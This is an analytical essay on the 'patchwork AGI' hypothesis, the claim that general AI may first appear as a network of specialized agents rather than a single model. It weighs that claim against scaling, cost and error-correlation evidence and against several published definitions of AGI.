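# Will general AI first arrive as a network of specialized agents?

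## What the claim says and which alternatives it competes with

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do. Most accounts of how it will arrive assume that a laboratory will train better and better models until a single model is general. A smaller number of researchers expect general ability to appear first in a group of AI agents, each strong at some things and weak at others. These agents would pass work to one another and together cover the range of human tasks before any one of them could.

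In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind write that AGI "may initially emerge" as a network of specialized agents, which they call the patchwork AGI hypothesis. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go much further and call networks of agents "the inevitable successor to monolithic scaling", where monolithic means built as one model. The claims also differ in kind. Tomašev and colleagues write about which arrives first, while Liao and colleagues argue mainly that networks learn more efficiently, which could be true even if a single model reaches AGI first.

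### A financial report by four agents

In this field, a model is the trained neural network itself, which takes in text or images and produces an output. A tool is an outside program the model can call, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter. An agent is a model run in a loop with a goal, some memory and a few tools. A scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and determines what runs next.

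Tomašev and colleagues use the example of a financial analysis report to show how agents might gain capabilities by working together. Agent A receives the request and acts as the orchestrator, which divides a task, assigns the parts, checks the results and combines them. Agent B has a search tool and collects market news and company filings. Agent C specialises in parsing documents and extracts revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, works out the trends from C's figures and B's market context. Agent A then writes the summary. The group can do financial analysis, a capability "that no individual constituent agent holds".

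That is true of the example, but partly because of how it is set up. B, C and D have different tools, but they may or may not be good at different things.

The distinction matters because of a result in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu et al., 2026). The paper defines an agent as a base model, a prompt that sets its role, and a set of tools. It calls a team homogeneous if every member has the same base model and heterogeneous if the base models differ, and it notes that most current multi-agent systems are homogeneous. A single agent can simulate a homogeneous team by reading the same history and taking on, at each step, the prompt and tools of whichever member would have acted next. It produces the same distribution of transcripts as the team if the tools behave predictably, the choice of the next member depends only on the visible history, and the randomness in the model's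 output is either switched off or shared.

Xu and colleagues also tested this, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, on benchmarks that included coding, mathematics, question answering and travel planning. The single agent matched the homogeneous teams and cost less because it did not have to reprocess the same background text for each member. It also matched one automatically designed team that mixed two base models, but they treat that as a pilot and say a single agent cannot simulate truly heterogeneous teams.

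If agents A to D all run on one model, a single agent with search, a parser and an interpreter could probably write the same report. The four agents would have different permissions but the same abilities. A team still has advantages when the work exceeds what one model can fit in its context, or when time is short and the parts can run in parallel. But the patchwork hypothesis depends on cases where C's model reads filings better than D's, D's model does statistics better than C's, and the report needs both skills.

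### Four scenarios

One alternative is the single-model path, in which **one generalist model works alone**. Liao and colleagues illustrate it with a 2022 statement by a DeepMind team that a generally capable agent "can be obtained through scaling data, compute and model parameters". The model may use tools, as a person uses a calculator, but it is unclear how much help it can have and still count as working alone.

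In **a swarm of copies of one generalist**, many instances of the same model work on one problem. If the model is already general, the swarm arrives after AGI and is no evidence of what came first. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this later stage, in which AGI agents combine into structures, such as fully automated corporations, that might together be superintelligent.

A swarm whose shared model is not yet general is hard to classify. Tomašev and colleagues allow that members of a network "may be copies or instances of a single base model", and they count scaffolds as a source of specialisation, because a scaffold tuned for one domain tends to make an agent worse at others. By that standard, copies in different scaffolds could form a patchwork. The result of Xu and colleagues suggests that this standard is too broad. One copy can change scaffolds between steps, so the swarm mostly adds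 speed and working memory, and very little complementary skill.

In a **designed network of specialists**, a single developer picks the members and decides how they connect. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes a "society" of domain specialists. According to the paper, the society would need to cover enough domains, resolve conflicts between specialists and pass structured information between them to have many of the useful properties of AGI.

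Liao and colleagues model the designed network as a directed graph without loops. Each node is an agent whose output becomes input for the agents downstream, as in the financial report, where D waits for B and C. In the simplest version, a router sends each input to one of *K* specialists. After training on *N* examples, a single learner's error shrinks roughly as *N*^(−1/*D*), where *D* is the dimension of the whole input space. The specialists' error shrinks as *K*·*N*^(−1/*d*), where *d* is the dimension of the hardest specialist's own region, which they assume is far smaller than *D*. To halve the error, the single learner needs 2^*D* times as much data and the specialists need 2^*d* times as much. With *D* = 20 and *d* = 5, that is about a million times as much data for the single learner and 32 times as much for the specialists.

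Nearly all of this gap comes from assuming that the single learner must cover the entire space as though it contained no regularities. A large network that found those regularities during training would avoid most of the penalty. Liao and colleagues also argue that a model trained on the average of many tasks ends in a compromise that is best for none of them. This argument holds only if no single setting of the parameters suits all the tasks, which is the point in dispute for very large models.

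General AI could first arrive as **an open network that nobody designed as a whole**, in which agents belong to many owners and find one another through shared communication standards. Tomašev and colleagues describe agents that delegate to better-placed agents or buy the skills they lack, possibly with no central orchestrator. General ability might build up slowly as skills accumulate, or come suddenly when someone introduces an orchestrator that distributes tasks better. It might go unnoticed at first. *Holos* (2026), which presents infrastructure for long-term collaboration among very large numbers of agents, also treats AGI as a possible property of a whole ecosystem. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) more loosely describes the next jump in machine intelligence as "plural, social" and closely tied up with people, rather than as a single vast mind.

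The claim is that either the designed network or the open network will come first. Tomašev and colleagues concentrate on the open one for safety reasons, because the developer of a designed system would at least have a chance to build in safeguards. That is no reason to think the open network is more likely, and the designed one seems easier to achieve, since someone is trying to make the parts fit.

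Both pictures are older than language models. Selfridge (1959), in *Pandemonium*, proposed a pattern recogniser made of many small detectors, or "demons", that work in parallel. Some respond to features such as a vertical line, others add up the evidence for a particular letter, and a last one picks the letter with the most support. Selfridge favoured this design partly because "quasi-independent modules" are easier to modify than a machine whose parts all interact. In 2006 Selfridge told Husbands, in *An Interview with Oliver Selfridge*, that people liked the idea but nobody used it. Minsky (1986), in the prologue to *The Society of Mind*, extended the idea to the whole mind, describing it as made of many small agents, "each mindless by itself". Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, traces the theory to a late-1960s robot that copied towers of children's blocks, for which no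 single method of seeing worked well enough. Singh also warns against taking "society" literally, because people are general-purpose while Minsky's agents are about the size of a subroutine. Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, came closest to the open network. In their "agoric" systems, named after the Greek marketplace, software objects with different owners sell services to one another, and prices guide the use of processor time and memory. They expected such a system to become intelligent in the way human society is, measured by the range of goals it can achieve and how quickly and efficiently it achieves them. In 2019 Drexler returned to the theme, modelling advanced AI as a collection of bounded services. Selfridge and Minsky, by contrast, were describing the inside of one mind, so their work supports the idea that narrow parts can add up to something general but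 has no bearing on whether networks will produce general AI before single models do.

### The trivial version and the exact one

Miller and Drexler point out that human society can do things no individual could. But society also includes its cleverest individual, which creates a problem for any claim that groups will reach general AI first. A network that includes the best model in the world can pass any task to that model and return its answer, so the network, if used well, can do at least everything the model can. When a single model becomes general, every network that includes it becomes general too. The claim that general AI will exist in a network no later than in a single model is therefore true whatever happens, so it can't serve as a prediction.

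The qualifier "used well" matters because a real network may send the task to the wrong member or garble the result on the way back. Liao and colleagues acknowledge evidence that adding agents often makes a system less reliable. But these failures show only that a network can waste its members' abilities, which doesn't make the claim nontrivial.

Counting people as part of the network also makes the claim too easy to satisfy. A network that can send its hard problems to human experts is generally capable already, and Tomašev and colleagues concede that human participation arguably "trivializes" the notion. They would still count a network, in a weaker sense, if it sets its own objectives and uses people only for narrow or physical tasks. Since the question is which kind of AI comes first, it seems cleaner to leave people out.

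The version worth arguing about is this:

> A group of AI agents, none of them generally capable alone, becomes generally capable by working together. The group can do materially more than its best member, and it reaches general capability meaningfully earlier than any single generalist model.

The first condition is that every member of the network, including the orchestrator, is sub-AGI, meaning that it falls short of general intelligence on its own. If one agent could have done all the work itself and delegated only to save money, then general AI arrived first as a single model, and the network is a way of running that model. The condition also has to apply to the underlying models as well as to the agents in their assigned roles. Otherwise anyone could turn a general model into four "narrow" agents by withholding tools from each.

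Second, the group's gain must be substantial. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across a broad enough set of cognitive domains. In a fair comparison, the best single member has the same tools as the network and a similar budget, for the reason Xu and colleagues give. A network that does what a frontier model already does at a tenth of the price would be commercially important but would not meet this condition.

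People may disagree about what kind of gain counts. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that an "archipelago" of isolated experts would be genuine general intelligence, even with no common principle connecting them. If so, a directory that forwards each question to the right expert might be enough. But many tasks people do require a mix of skills, as the financial report does. Experts that can't work together would fail at those tasks unless one of them had all the skills needed, so the gain probably has to include joint work as well as added breadth.

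The last condition is that the group must come first by some margin. Single models regularly acquire abilities that previously needed several components. This process is called absorption, and the delay before it happens is the absorption lag. If *T*_group is the date on which a group of sub-AGI agents first reaches general capability, and *T*_single is the date on which a single model does, the claim is that *T*_group + *m* ≤ *T*_single for some margin *m* greater than zero. If the lag at that level of ability were three weeks, the group would come first, but almost nobody would have reason to care. *m* has no natural value because it depends on what the forecast is for. A lead shorter than the usual gap between two releases of the same model line would be hard to tell apart from no lead at all, while a lead of a year or more would mean that people watching only for a general model had been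 watching for the wrong thing.

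## The argument for networks first, premise by premise

The case for networks needs six premises:

1. Single systems have uneven skills. Any one of them does some human tasks well and fails at others.
2. Different systems have different gaps, so one can do what another can't.
3. Large tasks divide into parts that suit narrow workers.
4. Coordination is cheap enough that passing work around doesn't use up the gain.
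5. Cost favours specialists over one large generalist model.
6. All of this holds before any one model fills its own gaps.

Unlike the other premises, the one about cost mainly explains why anyone would build a network, since a group of agents could be generally capable and still very expensive. Timing is the easiest premise to overlook. Even if the other five are true, a laboratory could release a general model before anyone has connected the specialists well enough. Most authors who favour networks write at length about the division of labour or cost but say little about dates.

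### Drexler's services and the critics of 2019

The fullest early version of the argument is *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which Drexler wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He starts from how researchers already develop AI, which is to pick a task, define success and train a system to do it. The product is a service, which delivers a bounded result using bounded resources and time. A translation system would still be a service even if it translated better than any human. As services take over more of AI research, AI improves faster, without any one system rewriting itself. One service would develop new services, so the collection could respond to an unfamiliar task by producing a system for it. Tomašev and colleagues name this model as a precedent for their patchwork hypothesis.

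Drexler relies most on task division and timing. He argues that services come first because research ordinarily produces them, while a unified general agent is an extra thing that somebody has to decide to build. It matters less whether existing systems have different gaps, since the collection can build a missing specialist when it needs one. The argument seems weakest on the service that builds these specialists. A system that can produce a competent worker for any task people do is already close to general, and if a single model provides that service, general AI has arguably arrived first as a single model. Drexler responds by dividing development itself into narrower services, so the argument then depends on how finely development can be divided.

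The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who published a summary of the report in January 2019, found services a plausible picture of the near term but thought more integrated systems could overtake them. One reason to think so is that, with enough data and computing power, a system trained end to end, meaning all at once on the final result, often outperforms one assembled from separately built parts.

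Richard Ngo, in *Comments on CAIS* (2019), was sceptical of many of the conclusions in Drexler's report on "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS). In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), he argued more specifically that some jobs, such as running a company, offer far too little data to train a system on them directly, so whoever does them well has to generalise from other experience. If he is right, nobody could fill these gaps in the network with specialists, and only a system with broader experience could do the jobs.

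In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson recast the dispute as a question of how much each AI system will do. AI is "lumpy" if a few large systems each do many things, rather than many smaller systems each doing a little. Hanson thought past technologies had mostly come in modest pieces, and he wanted a special reason to expect AI to be different. The points about end-to-end training and generalisation might be such reasons. If practice at one task improves performance at others, it makes sense to put many tasks into one training run.

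Developments since then have mostly supported the critics on training. In 2019, largely separate systems handled translation, summarising and programming, but large language models learned all three together. The services Drexler described as separate often turned out to be separate requests to the same model. Hanson's expectation has held up better for products, since many firms sell tools built around a handful of models, though tools that share a model also share most of its weaknesses.

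### Cost and local knowledge

Krier (2025), in a post reproduced as *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things"*, says that Drexler "anticipated much of this", though the details are slightly out of date. Krier works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the patchwork paper. Krier compares AGI to a market or a bureaucracy, which processes information at a scale no person could. Demand and cost shape such a system, and Krier expects many specialised systems and models of various sizes to develop in parallel because "that is what is economically viable".

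Tomašev and colleagues put the same idea more formally. They call AGI a "state of affairs", meaning a mature, decentralised economy of agents in which people mostly orchestrate and verify. They argue that a frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses choose something cheaper that is good enough. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, a custom model might still undercut them slightly.

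This is a good argument about which systems will do most of the work, but a weaker one about which will first be able to do all of it. A company that saves money by sending only its difficult invoices to a frontier model can still use that model for everything else, and if the model is general, a single model came first. Cost would decide the order of arrival only if it kept everyone from training or running a general model, and falling prices make that less likely. The "state of affairs" also includes people as orchestrators, which brings back the problem that the claim is too easy to satisfy if human help counts.

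Krier gives two further reasons in Benzell and Fradkin's interview, *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, though he says "I'm definitely not sure". First, returns to scaling models may diminish while the inputs grow more expensive, which would make it more worthwhile to get the most out of each model with a good scaffold. The second reason draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner can gather all the facts scattered among the people of an economy. Krier doubts that one giant model could guess them either, and expects a layer of software close to the user to handle private data, permissions, liability and preferences.

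Fradkin objected that a capable model should need little scaffolding to know when a calculator is available and use it. Fradkin added that most people who use scaffolded agents seem to get by with one of two general-purpose products, Claude Code or Codex. Krier answered that most legal departments probably use neither, and that both products already call on sub-agents and outside tools.

Krier is surely right that a model can't know what is in a firm's filing cabinet. But a new employee doesn't know either, and nobody concludes that the employee lacks general intelligence. A system needs access to local knowledge, and a single model can have that access as well as a network can. The two would differ in ability only if the single model couldn't use the files properly once it had them.

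*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* goes further and questions whether the economics applies to AI at all. People need markets and institutions because they can't share their internal states, because they learn slowly and lose a lot in passing on knowledge, and because someone busy with law can't practise medicine at the same time. AI systems may be able to split, merge and learn by sharing weights, the numbers that training sets inside a neural network. This objection is strong where one laboratory owns all the agents, but weaker where rival companies do, because they have little reason to share weights and their models may not be built to merge. So the economic argument fits the open network better than the designed one.

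### The analogy with evolutionary transitions

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue that earlier jumps in intelligence came from individuals combining into a new social unit rather than from better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and law stored it in institutions. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy.

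Two of the same authors, with a third, wrote *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) for the DeepMind Institute's essay series. They describe the major transitions in the history of life, from multicellular bodies to human culture, as highly social, and expect the next one to be too. They write that AGI may arrive through "societies of agents whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model". Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes their view that the collective intelligence will lie in the "rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms of the scaffold". Neely also reports their view that a good harness can often outperform a nominally smarter single model, and that performance isn't directly tied to who or what fills a role.

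Both essays depend on task division and easy coordination. They make little use of the idea that different systems have different gaps, and the point about roles even counts against it. If it hardly matters who fills a role, the gain comes from the organisation, not from complementary skills. Evans and his co-authors also describe an agent that copies itself, gives the copies subtasks and recombines the results, but those copies would all start with the same weaknesses.

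The biology supports the argument less than it first appears to. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) defines a major transition as one in which previously independent entities become components of a new unit and are tied together reproductively. AI agents don't reproduce in this sense. Even if that difference doesn't matter, an animal is a poor match for the patchwork, because nearly all its cells carry the same genome and it therefore resembles a swarm of copies that take on different roles. Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, are a better match because they descend from a separate kind of bacterium. But over time most of their genes moved to the host's nucleus or disappeared, and the partnership of unlike organisms became a single organism, which looks rather like absorption.

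The human examples have a different problem, because the scribe and everyone else who took part in language, law and bureaucracy were already generally intelligent. Their history shows that general intelligences can form a group that surpasses each of them. The patchwork hypothesis requires narrow members to form a general whole, and the clearest natural cases of that, such as neurons in a brain, are all inside one organism. The analogy with evolution also doesn't settle the timing, because when cells were forming colonies there was no counterpart to the laboratories now spending billions to improve single models.

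A third essay in the series, *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), argues that economic transformation depends on thresholds in how well agents coordinate as well as on the skills of each. This could be true whichever path comes first, since a general model might need years of organisational work around it before it changed the economy much.

Apart from Drexler, nearly all of these supporters of networks work at Google or with it, and several helped write more than one of the papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements would be.

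### How uneven single systems still are

To support the premise of uneven skills, Tomašev and colleagues observe that models can reason at PhD level on hard problems yet make embarrassing mistakes on easy ones. They also note that most models had a time horizon below three hours on software tasks.

The second observation is already out of date. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) define a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. They found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a three-hour horizon grows to roughly ten hours within a year. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a three-hour limit no longer counts in favour of networks.

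A horizon, though, measures how far a model gets along one dimension, mostly in software, so it doesn't show how uneven the model's abilities are. A model could work on code for a week and still fail at something a child can do. Claims about general ability therefore need evidence from outside software, and some of that evidence suggests that gaps remain. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, reports that OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their coding results had led people to expect. In the interview with Benzell and Fradkin, Krier says that current systems don't learn on the job as a new employee does, struggle with graphical software such as a music production program, and recombine existing ideas better than they invent new ones. Fradkin thought the last criticism might reflect a shifting standard, since nobody has a good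 test of creativity and most people don't invent new concepts either.

Some apparent gaps in a model's abilities also come from how it was tested. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize organisation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent explores unfamiliar environments and must work out the goal without instructions. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the model scored 62.7% with a neutral harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Most of the shortfall in the lower score came from losing the model's earlier reasoning, though a reader who saw only that score might have concluded that the model needed a partner with better exploration skills.

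A few prominent people think the gaps have closed altogether. In the same month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "For me personally, I do think we're there." If they are right, and no network reached AGI earlier, the patchwork hypothesis is already false. AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test. On the evidence above, single systems still look uneven, but much less so than when the hypothesis appeared in 2025.

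### Whether different systems have different gaps

Uneven skills help a network only if its members fail at different things. Suppose each agent can do 20% of the tasks people do. If the agents' abilities are independent, any one agent fails at a given task with probability 0.8, and all *n* fail at it with probability 0.8^*n*. The group can therefore do 1 − 0.8^*n* of the tasks, which is about 89% for ten agents. If all the agents have the same gaps, the group can do only 20% of the tasks, however many agents it has.

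Many cases fall in between. Suppose half of all tasks are beyond every current system, and the agents differ independently on the other half. Each agent's 20% is then two-fifths of the tasks within reach, and *n* agents cover 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^*n*) of the total.

| Agents | Independent gaps | Half of tasks beyond all of them | Identical gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% | 20% |
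| 10 | 89% | 49.7% | 20% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% | 20% |

In the middle case, coverage more than doubles with the first five agents and then stops growing. Someone who extrapolated from the early gains would badly overestimate the network's eventual coverage.

Coverage is even better when specialists don't overlap. Five that each cover a different 20% of tasks would cover everything, which is what the developer of a designed network would aim for. Jobs that combine several skills also favour the network. If a job has five parts, each drawn at random from the full range of tasks, one agent with 20% coverage can do all five about 0.03% of the time. Ten independent agents, each with the same coverage, can do so about 57% of the time, provided that someone can divide the job and send each part to an agent able to do it.

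The agents people run seem closer to the shared-gap cases. Most multi-agent systems use one base model throughout, as Xu and colleagues noted, so their agents have the same gaps except where prompts and tools change them. Copies can still help if something can recognise the right answer, because a model that solves a problem one time in ten will probably solve it at least once in thirty tries. But extra tries don't help with a problem the model can never solve. This fits Naam's finding from the experimental data that more agents reliably add speed, but the gains on harder problems shrink fast and may level off.

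Mixing models from different companies should help, but perhaps less than hoped, because laboratories train on much the same public text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, random mistakes would match only a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them on different designs. Agents doing long tasks may fail in more varied ways than models answering test questions. Still, the finding suggests that the best models to include in a network are also the ones whose weaknesses overlap the most.

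Krier's list of weaknesses shows the same thing more informally, since it is meant to describe current systems in general. If no existing agent learns on the job, connecting a hundred of them won't produce one that does, unless the scaffold supplies the learning, for example by keeping records that later agents read.

The premise is most plausible for systems trained on very different data. A model that predicts protein structures can do things no chatbot can do unaided, and vice versa, so their gaps are different. But such systems tend to be extremely narrow, and many do things that people can't do either, which adds little to coverage of the range of human abilities. To get from 80% to 100% of that range, a network would need specialists in the ordinary abilities that frontier models lack.

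Shared gaps also affect the timing. If a laboratory worked out how to make a model learn on the job, it would presumably put the method into its strongest model, which already has most of the other skills. That model would then gain the ability at about the same time as any network did. For a network to reach general AI first, the missing skill would have to appear in a specialist whose abilities nobody could quickly add to a frontier model, perhaps because a rival company owned it or because it depended on data that its owner wouldn't share. That could happen for some skills, but it would have to happen for every skill that the best single model still lacked.

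## Whether definitions of general AI can apply to a system of many models

The claim that a group of models will reach general capability before any single model does only makes sense if a group can count as generally intelligent. Most published definitions allow this, since they describe what a system must be able to do without specifying how it works. But several are so loose that an ordinary company would meet them.

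### Reward in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed the broadest definition. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent answers with an action. The agent, written π, is just a rule that turns the history so far into the next action, or into probabilities over actions. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward π can expect in environment μ, on a scale that never exceeds 1. Universal intelligence, written Υ, is a weighted sum of these values:

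> Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate, and *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight, and the formula gives simpler ones more. An environment with a 10-bit description gets a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit description about one millionth. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data.

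They place no restriction on what is inside the agent, which could even be "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard", so a network of models qualifies if it has a single input and a single output. A network can also score higher than any of its members. Suppose one specialist scores 0.9 in half the environments, by weight, and 0.1 in the rest, while another does the reverse. Each averages 0.5. A network that always uses the better specialist for each environment averages 0.9, but some part of it has to work out which kind of environment it is in, and any reward lost while doing so lowers the score.

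The formula is much less useful for deciding when general AI arrives. It has no threshold score above which a system counts as general. Because the environment waits for each action, a network that takes a century to answer scores as well as one that takes a second, and the score doesn't depend on how much computing either one uses. Legg and Veness (2011) add in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is computable only in the limit, so it is hard to turn into a practical test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the formula's heavier weighting of simple environments. This weighting matters for networks because a specialist in something complicated, such as tax law, adds almost nothing to the score.

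### Jobs, percentiles and new skills

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Chinese commentator 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, identifies three conditions in this definition: a wide range of work, better results than people get, and a high degree of autonomy. The plural "systems" could include a network. Read literally, it would even cover a translation program, a bookkeeping program and a coding program that never communicate, as long as they cover most jobs between them. It is also unclear whether "humans" means individual workers or the teams that do much of the valuable work, which are far harder to outperform.

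*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates systems separately on breadth and performance, and judges them by what they can do, regardless of how they do it. "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In the version of the table given by *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), "Virtuoso" performance means the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo each reach it in one narrow field. A system combining the two would reach that level in only two games. A network with enough such specialists could count as broad, provided it could also learn. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, makes the breadth requirement more specific by listing the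 areas of human cognition that an AGI should match.

François Chollet's 2019 definition is the least favourable to a patchwork. Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what its designers built in and how much experience it has had. The definition can apply to a network, but a specialist's existing skill earns the network little credit because it came from training or design. The measure depends on how quickly the network handles a task for which nobody prepared any of its members. In Drexler's collection of services, nearly all the credit would go to the service that develops new services. ARC-AGI-3 includes a measure of this kind, since it counts actions as well as successes. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels.

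### Adding up the best scores

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

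They explicitly exclude "a superhuman aggregate" of everything educated people collectively know. This limits the human standard to one person but doesn't require the AI to be one model, so one could score a network by taking the best available result in each domain.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Best of the two | Perfect specialists for all but memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
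| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 57 | 90 |

The combined system scores 57, the same as GPT-5 alone, because GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in every domain and in every smaller ability that makes up the domains. This is a weak test of the patchwork idea, because one company built both models and meant GPT-5 to replace GPT-4. A better test would include models from rival companies and specialized models, but Hendrycks and colleagues give scores only for these two.

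The table is more informative about what a network would have needed in 2025. Adding perfect vision and hearing to GPT-5 brings the total to 67. Most of the remaining 33 points are for memory and speed, which a network can't easily get by consulting a specialist. The whole system has to remember yesterday's conversation, for instance. If specialists filled every gap except memory storage, the total would be 90. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with that score and no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia.

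A developer could have the network keep notes in a database, but Hendrycks and colleagues object to such outside aids. They call them "capability contortions" and say they create a "brittle illusion of general capability". One example is using a very long context window, the text a model can take in at once, to make up for the inability to store new memories. They say long contexts are expensive and fail on work that builds up over days or weeks. Another example is using a search tool to make up for unreliable recall. They say search retrieves facts without giving the model any lasting experience.

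This objection allows for a system with several parts, since the paper suggests that long-term memory could be a separate module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. Much of the complaint is about performance, so it could be wrong in a particular case. If a network with shared records remembered a month of work as well as an educated adult, it would be hard to call its memory an illusion. Whoever runs the test decides whether the network may consult those records during it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists the memory conditions among the choices that Hendrycks and colleagues leave open, along with the weighting of domains and whether answering prompts is enough.

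Adding scores also lets strength in one domain hide the absence of another, a problem raised by *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025). Under a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, GPT-4, GPT-5 and the imagined 90-point network would all get zero, because each scores zero in at least one domain. A total of separate specialists' scores also doesn't measure whether they can work together. Following a film takes sight, hearing and working memory at once, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, so a network with the best hearing and vision could still fail to follow one.

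### One person or a large organisation

*From AGI to ASI* compares AGI with one person and superintelligence with a large organisation. It describes an AGI as "roughly as intelligent as a single human", performing at about the median level on most cognitive tasks. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform large groups of experts in virtually every field. The paper imagines tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, perhaps in a tenth of the time. It might consist of millions of instances. The paper sets such a high standard partly to avoid having to say where an individual ends and a collective begins.

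*From AGI to ASI* lists large collectives of agents as one of four routes from AGI to ASI, alongside scaling, new technical paradigms and AI that improves AI. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay by the paper's lead author, also places "Improving agent coordination" between AGI and ASI. Two months earlier, in the same essay series, Bratton and colleagues had placed societies of agents before AGI. Matija Franklin co-wrote both *From AGI to ASI* and the paper that proposed the patchwork hypothesis.

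The two orders conflict less than they seem to. *From AGI to ASI* covers what happens once AGI exists, however it came about, and does not argue that coordination can't matter sooner. Its "system" with median human ability also need not be a single model. But its choice of standard affects whether a single model or a network reaches AGI first. If the standard is one median person, the best single models were already close by 2026, which leaves a network little time to get there first. If the standard is a large organisation, a collective is the natural candidate, but it could easily consist of millions of copies of a model that was already general.

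### Companies, libraries and hired people

A corporation can do accounts, law, engineering and marketing, and would meet most of these definitions if they weren't limited to AI. Theories of group agency address whether it is one agent or merely many people. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit count a group as an agent if it has a view of how the world is, has goals, and can act on that view to pursue its goals. They also argue that a group can't always get a coherent view by polling its members.

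Suppose three AI agents must decide whether to publish a financial report, and the rule is to publish if and only if the revenue figures are right and the filings are current. One agent accepts both conditions, another accepts only the figures, and the third accepts only the filings. A majority accepts each condition, but a majority also votes against publishing, so the majority positions are inconsistent under the rule. The group can avoid this by voting only on the two conditions and applying the rule to the results, but then it publishes a report that most of its members would have held back. List and Pettit take such cases as a reason to attribute to the group attitudes of its own, which nobody can infer from the members' attitudes one question at a time.

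A designed network can have a procedure of this kind, so it could be an agent in List and Pettit's sense. An open market of agents probably has no common view or goal. This lack matters more for OpenAI's definition, which requires a high degree of autonomy, than for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which measures ability and leaves autonomy out. A market that reliably returned a good answer to whatever a customer submitted would be generally capable even if it wasn't an agent.

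Humanity with the internet is the extreme case, since it can do whatever any person can. *From AGI to ASI* notes an absurd consequence: people could count as superintelligent at any task by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. The limits of ten years and 2010 technology are meant to rule this out. A person with a library is a simpler case. The library adds a great deal of knowledge, but the person was already generally intelligent. This suggests removing each component in turn and seeing what the rest can do. The library can't do anything without the person, who can still learn, plan and reason about something new without the library.

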